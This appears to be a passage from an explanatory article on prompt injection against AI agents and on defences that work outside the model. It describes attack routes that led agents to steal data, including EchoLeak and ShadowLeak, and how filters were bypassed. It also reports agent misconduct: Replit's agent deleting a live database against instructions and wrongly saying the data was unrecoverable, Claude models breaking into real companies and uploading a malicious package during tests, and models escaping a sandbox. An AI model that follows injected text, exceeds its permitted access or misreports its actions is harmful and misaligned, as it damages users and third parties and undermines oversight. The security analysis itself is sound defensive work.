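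The table shows the aims the researchers identified in all 15,387 instructions. Some instructions had more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than 15,387.

| Aim | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from using personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
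| Replace the system's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets or the system prompt | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but attack and defence are hard to tell apart. A website owner who makes visiting AI systems produce random numbers may only want to stop them from copying the site. Clearly dangerous instructions were rare. Thirteen tried to obtain secrets or system prompts, and 157 of the disruptive instructions tried to get an agent to run a command, in some cases one that would delete files or database tables.

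If only promotion, theft and these commands count as hostile, the rate falls to roughly one page in a million. At that rate, the detector in the earlier example would raise about 10,500 false alarms for each hostile page it caught.

Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions, and 99% of the instructions openly told the AI system to do a different task. Both figures partly reflect the search method, since searching for well-known phrases will mostly find attacks that use them.

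### How models responded to the pages

To see whether these instructions worked, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise a page containing each. Every model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

Models followed 3.9% of the injected instructions when they received only the page's text, but 1.1% when they received its full code. The code can show that an instruction was hidden from human readers, while in plain text it looks like any other sentence. Small models reading plain text followed the most, at 8.0%. The two closed commercial models followed 0.6% across all formats and explicitly pointed out the injection in 25.1% of runs.

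Some of the low rates are misleading. When models received the server's entire response, they followed only 0.2% of the instructions, but 25.8% of the runs ended in an error, usually because the input was too long. In six runs across the whole experiment, a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

The experiment measured only what the models wrote. The models had no tools, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would have taken a harmful action. It also gave each distinct instruction equal weight, although some appear on thousands of pages and others on only one.

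### Signs of growth

In *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google describes a similar search of several Common Crawl archives. Detections of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the counts, so the increase could represent very few pages. Most attempts at theft or destruction looked like experiments or pranks by individual website authors. Google found no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025, but it expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

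Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) records a much steeper rise, based on data from the company's security products. Detections of long malicious prompts increased about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of everything observed in May, while detections of short ones stayed about the same. Check Point sees this as a sign that indirect injection is growing, because attacks in web pages and documents tend to be longer than those users type.

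That is an inference from length, and there are other possible explanations. Check Point Research notes that agents have begun to process more long documents. This gives a detector more text in which to find attacks, but also more harmless text to flag by mistake. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts would report a rate of about 1% even if there were no attacks.

Some of the clearest evidence that hidden instructions are used in practice involves ordinary businesses. Check Point cites a Microsoft investigation that found 50 cases, from 31 companies, of instructions hidden in links for summarising a page with AI. Clicking such a link could store a note in the assistant's memory to treat the company as a trusted source. The companies wanted more favourable recommendations, much like the sellers in Wang and colleagues' simulations.

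Attackers also write text to mislead the AI models that check their code. In March 2026, Cloudflare, which runs customers' programs on its network, found scripts written to deceive its AI detection systems. One contained thousands of lines of comments, in several languages, assuring AI reviewers that the code was safe. Cloudflare found them during a surge in scripts used to route internet traffic through its network. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) doesn't report how many scripts contained such comments or whether any got past its detectors.

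Cloudflare then added similar comments to 100 scripts it knew to be malicious or abusive and showed them to seven models. The models detected 67.3% of the unaltered scripts on average. They detected 53.3% when comments took up a very small share of the script, but 99% when comments took up a large share, as in the script from March. The drop to 53.3% may exaggerate the effect of the comments, because they take up a smaller share of a longer script, and the models missed more malicious code in long scripts anyway.

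### From planted text to a successful attack

A planted instruction does harm only if an agent opens the page, its software passes the relevant part of the page to the model, the model follows the instruction, and the agent has the access needed to carry it out. Software that extracts only a page's visible text, for example, would discard most of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found.

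An agent that read a million pages chosen at random from the Common Crawl sample would come across about eight with injections. If it followed 1.6% of the injected instructions, it would follow roughly one for every eight million pages it read, probably an instruction to write nonsense.

Real agents don't choose pages at random, however. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular websites and more common in some categories, such as job listings and shopping. An attacker can also send an instruction straight to a chosen target, as the supplier does by emailing the bookkeeper, instead of waiting for her assistant to find a web page.

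The searches also miss many kinds of attack. Common Crawl doesn't include private mailboxes, internal documents or pages behind a login. A website can show an instruction to AI agents and an ordinary page to everyone else. A search for known English phrases misses instructions in images, most instructions in other languages and any with unfamiliar wording. It would also miss fake safety warnings like those in Zendel and colleagues' study, which contain no instruction. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound. The searches are most likely to miss carefully made attacks, so the crudeness of the known examples is weak evidence about what a skilled attacker would do.

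### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak

Many of the best-known incidents are demonstrations by security researchers, who reported a weakness in a real product before anyone was known to have exploited it. In June 2025, Microsoft and the security company Aim Security disclosed one such weakness, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot retrieved that email while working on something else, the instructions could make it collect other data and send it to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

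Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) describes three protections that failed. Microsoft's injection detector didn't recognise the email as an attack. A filter that should have removed outgoing links missed one type of link. The last protection was a rule that allowed connections only to approved web addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that could pass the data on to the attacker. This rule was external enforcement, but its list was too broad. Copilot had also handled a stranger's email together with the company's confidential data, which exposed that data to the attack.

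Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These scores reflect how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do, not how often attacks happen. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The subtitle of *EchoLeak* uses the term "real-world" exploit, which is accurate in that the exploit worked on a real product.

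ShadowLeak was a similar weakness in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that carries out long research tasks. If a user had connected the agent to Gmail, an email with hidden instructions could make it search the mailbox for sensitive information and send what it found to an attacker's web address. Researchers reported the problem in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August.

There is no evidence that ShadowLeak had victims either. But as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, the agent sent the data from the provider's servers, so the theft might have left no trace on the user's computer or in the employer's security records. A lack of customer complaints is therefore only weak evidence that nobody was harmed, and the provider's records would be better evidence.

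### An unauthorised release of Cline

In February 2026, an attacker published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, and thousands of people or automated systems downloaded it. Cline's developers had been using a Claude-powered AI agent to sort problem reports submitted by the public on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which summarises a post from the grith.ai blog, the attacker put an instruction in the title of one of these reports, and the agent followed it.

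The agent's job was to sort reports, which doesn't require permission to publish software, but Willison (2026) explains that its workflow shared stored files with the workflow that published new versions of Cline. An attacker who hijacked the agent's workflow could use those files to reach the credentials in the publishing workflow. Someone had already reported the weakness to Cline privately, but Cline did not deal with the report promptly.

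On February 17, the attacker used a stolen credential to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, another AI agent, without asking for it. The release was downloaded about 4,000 times over eight hours before Cline withdrew it. Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious and found no evidence that the release had exposed users' data. The attacker could have used the same access to distribute something much more harmful.

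The consequences are better established than the route. The maintainers' advisory, which The Hacker News (2026) quoted, confirms that an unauthorised party used a compromised credential to publish the release. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the attacker "reportedly" exploited the agent through the injection. If that is right, the main protection missing was separation between the two workflows. Better training might have led the model to ignore the instruction, but separate storage would have blocked this route to the credentials even if the model had followed it.

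### A deleted database

Agents can also do serious damage when nobody is attacking them. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database. He had told the agent in writing to make no changes without his permission. The agent also told him the data could not be restored, but he restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

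Lemkin's rule was only text that the agent was supposed to follow, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the database. An injection detector would not have helped, because there was no hostile text to find. Limiting the agent to a development copy would have protected the live data regardless of why the agent went wrong.

### Test models on the real internet

A prompt can also give a model false information about where it is working. In tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, several Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a fourth in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

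Each test asked the model to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet reachable. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the tests, had noticed. Nobody had planted instructions for the models to find, so these incidents were not prompt injections.

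The models responded to the real internet in different ways:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. It obtained passwords and other credentials, as well as access to several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it during the hour or so that it was available. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to enter the company's database.
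- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same run, it usually continued the attack, so stopping may have been a matter of luck.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

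Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable if the internet were real. It then concluded that everything was simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, and never reconsidered.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models arguably had good reason to think the targets were simulated. In September, after studying the first three incidents more closely, it changed its assessment and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

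In reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions didn't change meaningfully, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed other copies of Mythos 5 individual tool outputs from the incident, without the rest of the task, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. As in AISI's replay of its own incident, the model's judgement was worse during the task than outside it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the two cases had different causes, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

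A better prompt might have prevented some of the harm. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack, and Opus 4.7 attacked much less often in reruns that included signs it was not authorised. But telling a model that it has no internet access doesn't cut off its access, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

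On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's models did not have to break through a barrier, because they used a connection that should not have been there.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the first three incidents. The classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them. A newer monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated.

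### Why incident reports don't give rates

These cases show what can go wrong, but not how often. To calculate a failure rate, researchers would need to know how many times people used a product and how many times it failed, and companies rarely publish either number. Security researchers report the weaknesses they find, so a product with many published flaws may simply have attracted more of their attention.

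Victims may not notice an attack either. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time of its July report, and neither had detected the intrusion. A company can also miss cases in its own records. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs but left out a group of runs that also had internet access, including the one with Opus 4.6. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records and found no further incidents of similar or greater severity.

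The July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure how likely a model is to attack a real system when it has the opportunity, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of those runs offered one. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

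## Enforcement outside the model: what it guarantees and what it costs

The agents in the Replit and Cline incidents had access that their jobs didn't require. No prompt, detector or training method examined so far is certain to stop every attack, so a developer can limit what the agent is able to do, on the assumption that attackers will sometimes mislead it.

### Removing access that a task doesn't need

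Least privilege applies to an agent's account as well as its tools. If the assistant logs in with the bookkeeper's account, it can do everything she can. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there. Giving the assistant a separate account with narrower permissions avoids this.

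Software can also limit the agent's tools for each task. With a defence called Tool Filter, a model lists the tools that the user's request calls for, and the software removes the others before the agent reads any outside material. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that this cut successful injections from 152 to 20 in tests on AgentDojo. According to *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), such lists aren't enough because they don't restrict how the agent uses each tool. If the bookkeeper wants the assistant to email the summary to her manager, the assistant has to keep its mail tool, which it can use to write to anyone.

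A sandbox can hold only the files a program needs and no stored passwords, so a hijacked program finds little to steal. Network rules limit where the program can send any data it finds, but they have to cover indirect routes. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, notes that loading an image or showing the user a link can also carry data out. A list of approved addresses can leave such a route open, as it did in EchoLeak.

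The software can hold irreversible actions, such as payments, until a person approves them. People approve frequent prompts out of habit, so this works best when prompts are rare. Backups can make some deletions reversible, but only if the agent can't reach the backups. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a database incident in which the agent could reach both the live data and the recovery data.

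### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a simple test for the risk of data theft. An agent is at risk if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The bookkeeper's assistant has all three. If it lacked any one of them, an attacker couldn't use the supplier's email to steal the bank statement.

Willison lists 14 products and features, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025, in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the way the stolen data got out. But a vendor can't do this for users who connect their own tools. One GitHub connector alone supplied the whole trifecta, because it could read reports that anyone could file, read private code and publish changes.

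Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent should work under supervision, such as human approval. Meta's last property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes such as deleting a file, even if no data leaves the firm.

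The bookkeeper's firm could follow the rule in several ways. It could let the assistant read only emails from trusted senders, but the summary would leave out new suppliers. It could keep the assistant away from private data, which is hard with a mailbox. Or it could let the assistant send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after the bookkeeper has checked the draft. This last option would keep most of the assistant's usefulness, but its safety would depend partly on how carefully she checks.

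Access can also change during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts on the open internet with no access to internal systems. It may later enter those systems if the software first permanently cuts off its outside communication. Hostile text from the web may still be in the agent's input, but the agent can no longer send anything to the attacker.

Meta says that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or against excessive privileges. Replit's agent could have satisfied the rule, since it had access to sensitive systems and could make changes but had read no hostile text. The rule also doesn't stop an injection from putting false information in an answer.

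### Planning before reading

Some tasks need private data, untrusted text and outgoing messages. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to build agents for such tasks. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, so each design gives up some flexibility.

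In the strictest design, the *action selector*, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results, so text in a tool's output can't hijack it. A customer service agent, for example, might only be able to send customers a link to their last order or point them to the password settings.

A *plan-then-execute* agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If it is asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. Malicious instructions in a calendar entry can't add another recipient or another step, but they can change the text of the email.

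*Map-reduce* gives each document to a separate model with no dangerous tools and restricts what that model can return. Suppose the bookkeeper wants this month's invoices sent to an accountant. A separate model reads each file and may answer only whether that file is an invoice. Instructions in a hostile file can cause that file to be sent by mistake, but they can't make the agent send others.

The *dual LLM* design, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses a planning model with tools and a quarantined model without them. Only the quarantined model reads untrusted text. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a label, and the planning model can tell a tool to use the labelled value without seeing it. *Code-then-execute* extends this by having the planning model write the whole task as a program.

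The remaining design, *context minimisation*, protects against users. A car dealer's chatbot could turn a customer's request into a database search and then delete the request from the model's input. If the request tried to talk the chatbot into a discount, that text would no longer be in the input when the model wrote its reply.

### CaMeL and an email to a colleague

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses a planning model that writes programs and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text. It also records where each piece of data came from. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's central component as a custom interpreter, ordinary software that runs the program and checks every tool call against a policy.

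Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to send her colleague Priya the document mentioned in yesterday's meeting notes. A system like this would proceed as follows:

1. The planning model sees her request but not the notes. It writes a program that opens the notes, extracts the document's name and Priya's address, fetches the document and emails it.
2. The interpreter opens the notes and records that their text comes from a file that other people can edit.
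3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns a document name and an address. The interpreter stores both and records that they came from the notes.
4. The interpreter fetches the document and records who has permission to read it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the recipient and the document against the firm's policy.

Now suppose an attacker has added a line to the notes that gives the attacker's address as Priya's. The quarantined model may return that address. The planning model never receives the line, so the attacker can't add a step that searches for bank statements. But the program still sends a document to whatever address the quarantined model returns, so separating the two models would not be enough to protect the document.

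If the firm allows a document to go only to people who may already read it, the attacker's address fails the policy check in step 5 and the email is stopped. According to Kashyap and colleagues, CaMeL then needs the user's confirmation to continue. The plan did come from the user, so a policy that checked only the plan's origin would have let the email through.

If the attacker instead replaced the document's name in the notes with that of another file Priya is allowed to read, the check would also miss the change, and she would receive the wrong file.

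### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, makes this record-keeping precise by giving every piece of data two labels. One marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that FIDES and CaMeL both use the dual LLM design to keep untrusted data away from the planning model.

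When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is. Only people who may read both pieces may read the result. If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, then

R(x combined with y) = R(x) ∩ R(y).

Suppose the bookkeeper, her manager and the auditor may read a forecast, and the bookkeeper, her manager and a supplier may read an email. Then only the bookkeeper and her manager may read a summary of both.

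FIDES uses these labels in two basic policies. An agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the choice of action, and it may send data only to people who may read it. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies the same method to command-line agents, explains that if an action needs to satisfy only one of these policies, the agent can send data to someone not already allowed to read it, provided untrusted text did not influence the decision. For example, the agent could send a bank statement to a new auditor if the bookkeeper asked it to, but not if the request came from a stranger's email.

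An agent that hid all untrusted text from its planning model couldn't handle a request such as "If anyone has asked for a meeting, put it in my calendar." FIDES can ask the quarantined model whether anyone has asked for a meeting and show the planning model only a yes-or-no answer. An attacker can falsify that answer but can't insert a new instruction into it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successes against FIDES, but they reclassified these after inspection. In such cases, the software had blocked the action, the policy allowed it, or the attack had only changed some text. The zero therefore means only that no attack broke the policy, and some attacks may still have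 done harm.

The labels in this test were also unusually well placed, because Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A firm labelling its own data wouldn't know in advance where attackers would put their instructions.

The table shows how many ordinary tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
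|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Average completion across the four environments fell from 84.3% for the unprotected agent to 50.0% for FIDES with checks. Adding the checks to an ordinary agent lowered it further, to 41.9%.

Some of this loss should shrink as models improve. GPT-4o often confused the labelled values or made unnecessary tool calls. When Costa and colleagues replaced it with the reasoning model o1, completion of the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

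Other failures were intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and the policy forbids a payment once untrusted text has influenced the decision. In banking and Slack, more than 40% of tasks require actions that depend on what the agent reads. A better model can't complete these tasks under the same policy unless the developer also gives it a safe way to learn what it needs from the text.

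### Permissions written for each request

Progent (Shi et al.) checks each tool call against a list of rules instead of tracking data. A rule can cover a tool's inputs as well as its name, so it can allow messages to one colleague and block messages to everyone else. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to do what Alice's email says. At first, the rules let the agent only find that email. The email contains a to-do list, which says to summarize recent emails and post the summary on Slack. The language model therefore proposes letting the agent read those emails and post a message. One of the emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, and the model may be misled into proposing to allow that too.

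Ordinary software compares the old and new rules and works out whether the change would allow anything new. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the rules P allow, the software applies new rules P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other change needs approval, so an attacker who misleads the language model can't silently give the agent new permissions. But Alice's legitimate request and the attacker's request both arrive by email and need new permissions, so the approver still has to tell them apart.

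With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and kept the agent about as useful as before. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues set the system to approve every expansion of the agent's permissions automatically, to imitate a careless user. This effectively turned off the protection against new permissions, so these results measure how well the language model wrote the rules. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, few enough for people to read them properly.

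*CLAWGUARD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes the rules for a task before the agent uses any tool, so outside text can't influence them. The user then reviews the rules. For a request to summarise blog posts and save the result, the rules might allow one website and one folder and forbid the agent to run commands. Fixed rules, which the task rules can't override, protect places such as the folder with the user's login keys.

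ClawGuard also covers attacks that FIDES leaves out. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, but many agents use tools and "skills" (packages of instructions and scripts) from outside suppliers, who can hide attacks in them. Without ClawGuard, the five recent models that Zhao and colleagues tested withstood at least 92.78% of attacks in web pages and files on each benchmark, but on average only 56.67% of attacks in skills. ClawGuard raised that average to 86.67%.

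During these security tests, ClawGuard refused every action that would normally need the user's approval. This made it as strict as possible, so users who approve some of those actions may get less protection. Zhao and colleagues report that ClawGuard didn't make agents less useful on three benchmarks of harmless tasks.

### Isolated workers and a comparison on the same tasks

Most agents keep everything they read in their input until the task ends, which gives an injected instruction several chances to work. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured this on tasks with four tool calls. Attacks succeeded 60.53% of the time when the injection arrived with the first tool's output, 15.38% with the second, and 0% with the fourth.

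AgentSys gives each tool's output to a temporary worker model. The main model specifies in advance what information the worker should return, such as a name and an email address. The worker returns only a short structured answer, and the original text never reaches the main model. If the worker proposes an action with outside effects, another model checks it against the user's request.

Wen and colleagues compared AgentSys with other systems on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o mini. The table includes the number of tokens each system processed, a rough measure of its running cost.

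| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.54% | 48.27% | 30.66% | 0.82 million |
| Progent | 63.42% | 47.04% | 7.17% | 2.60 million |
| AgentSys | 64.36% | 52.87% | 0.78% | 3.25 million |
| CaMeL | 29.97% | 33.39% | 0% | 6.09 million |

AgentSys looks best overall, and it uses about four times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. But it offers no guarantee like CaMeL's. The software checks that the worker's answer has a valid format, but a name or address in that answer can still contain an instruction. The model that checks the workers' actions doesn't check the main model's tool calls, so an instruction that gets through could still trigger one of those calls.

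CaMeL stopped every attack in this comparison but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the unprotected agent. When Kashyap and colleagues tested it with GPT-5.1, however, CaMeL completed 77.0% of tasks, compared with 98.4% without a defence, but withstood only 54.8% of attack scenarios.

The model probably explains part of the difference in completion, since CaMeL relies on it to write a correct program. The security results differ partly because Kashyap and colleagues' agent works through shell commands. A single command can run almost any program, which makes a policy on tool calls harder to write. In 15 of their 126 attack scenarios, the hostile instruction was also in the user's own request, which designs like CaMeL trust. Those 15 can account for at most 12 of the 45 percentage points by which CaMeL fell short. Both comparisons come from developers of competing systems, who had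 less reason to tune CaMeL than their own systems.

### Enforcement in the operating system

Kashyap and colleagues' system, Argus, works in the kernel, the core of an operating system. Programs have to send the kernel a request to open a file, start another program or use the network. The agent can't carry out an attacker's instruction on that computer without such a request, however the attacker words it. Argus compares these requests with the user's task, blocks those that don't fit and reports the block to the agent, which can then look for another way to finish the task.

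With Argus, the share of attack scenarios that succeeded in at least one of five runs fell from 97.3% to 38.9% for GPT-5.1, from 55.9% to 27.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 56.8% to 36.9% for GLM-5.2 and from 8.1% to zero for Claude Opus 4.7. The agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by an average of only 0.7 percentage points. But Argus raised false alarms in 27.9% of harmless runs with GLM-5.2.

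These results are much weaker than one might expect from a system that controls every file and connection. Argus was good at stopping attacks that started unusual programs or contacted sensitive destinations. It did much worse against attacks that used ordinary file reads, searches and web requests, because legitimate work involves the same kernel operations. For these, Argus uses a language model to judge whether the action fits the user's request. Software outside the agent does the blocking, but it relies on the model's judgement, which can be wrong.

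### Which systems faced adaptive attacks

Most of the figures above, including the AgentDojo results for FIDES and CaMeL and the main results for Progent and ClawGuard, come from fixed attacks, which don't adapt to the defense. That limitation matters less for rules that ordinary software applies exactly. If the assistant can't send mail outside the firm, rewording an email won't change that. But an attacker can adapt to a language model that writes the rules, reads the text or judges the action.

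Wen and colleagues wrote an attack aimed at AgentSys's structured answers, and it raised the attack success rate from 0.78% to 1.43%. An automated attacker that revised its attempts succeeded 2.06% of the time overall and 6.94% of the time in banking. These rates are still low, but the attacks ran against one older model, and a stronger attacker might do better.

Shi and colleagues also tested Progent against an adaptive attack that exploits users' mistakes, and report that it still prevented many attacks. The tests of Argus included six scenarios designed to probe its rules and 15 that tried to shut it down. None of the 15 succeeded, because the agent can't reach the program that runs Argus. Six scenarios are too few to show how well its rules would withstand a determined attacker.

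### Where the guarantees stop

A guarantee covers only what the policy says. If the firm's policy treats its shared folder as trusted, and a supplier can upload files there, the software will treat an injection in one of those files as trusted text. If the list of people who may read a document is too long, the software will let the agent send it to the wrong person. Users can also weaken a policy. Shi and colleagues warn that a vague request or a mistaken approval can give the agent more access than it needs.

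Policies on actions also don't ensure that answers are true. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to send a colleague a summary of three emails. The quarantined model follows an instruction in one of the emails to write an empty summary, and the agent sends it to the colleague, as the policy allows. Fake safety warnings like those in Zendel and colleagues' study would be harder to notice, because the answer would look normal. Costa and colleagues point out that a stricter policy could require the message to come from trusted data, but this would prevent the agent from sending summaries of strangers' emails.

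The main trade-off in all of these designs is that limiting the influence of outside text restricts what an attacker can do with it, but also how much use the agent can make of what it reads. Some influence is unavoidable, because even a summary has to reflect what the emails say. A firm may lose little by blocking payments while an agent summarizes a mailbox, but it would lose much more by applying the same rule to an assistant whose job is to read invoices and pay them.

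### Whether strong models make the restrictions unnecessary

Some developers argue that strong models with several guardrails can now handle hostile text without these losses. Cat Wu of Anthropic said in 2026 that almost everyone at the company used Claude Code's auto mode, and that the mode had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Her colleague Thariq Shihipar joked that the company should have titled its article on auto mode "defeating the lethal trifecta".

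Other tests besides the Trajectory Labs test of auto mode support their side. In Kashyap and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 withstood 91.9% of attack scenarios without any defence. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 withstood 97.62% of the attacks hidden in skills, and ClawGuard could improve on that by only 2.38 percentage points. If attackers were limited to attacks like these, few developers would accept FIDES's drop of more than 30 percentage points in task completion in exchange for the extra protection.

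But attackers can improve, as Gray Swan's stronger automated attacker showed against Opus 5. Willison also doubts that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests, using a program that also steals data. Coding agents normally follow a package's set-up instructions, so neither the agent nor a checker has an obvious reason to refuse. In a sandbox with no secrets, the same program would find nothing worth stealing, so Willison wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

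Developers can combine the two approaches. When Shi and colleagues added Progent to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. The burden of external enforcement varies widely. Removing a mail tool from an assistant that only writes summaries has almost no downside, and a sandbox has little if the task doesn't need anything outside it. Tracking every piece of data is much more burdensome, and is easier to justify for an agent that handles payments or confidential records.

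David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also favours limits outside the model. OpenAI's enterprise guide tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds. At the bookkeeper's firm, this could mean letting the assistant read and summarise the mailbox on its own but requiring the bookkeeper to confirm any message to a new address.
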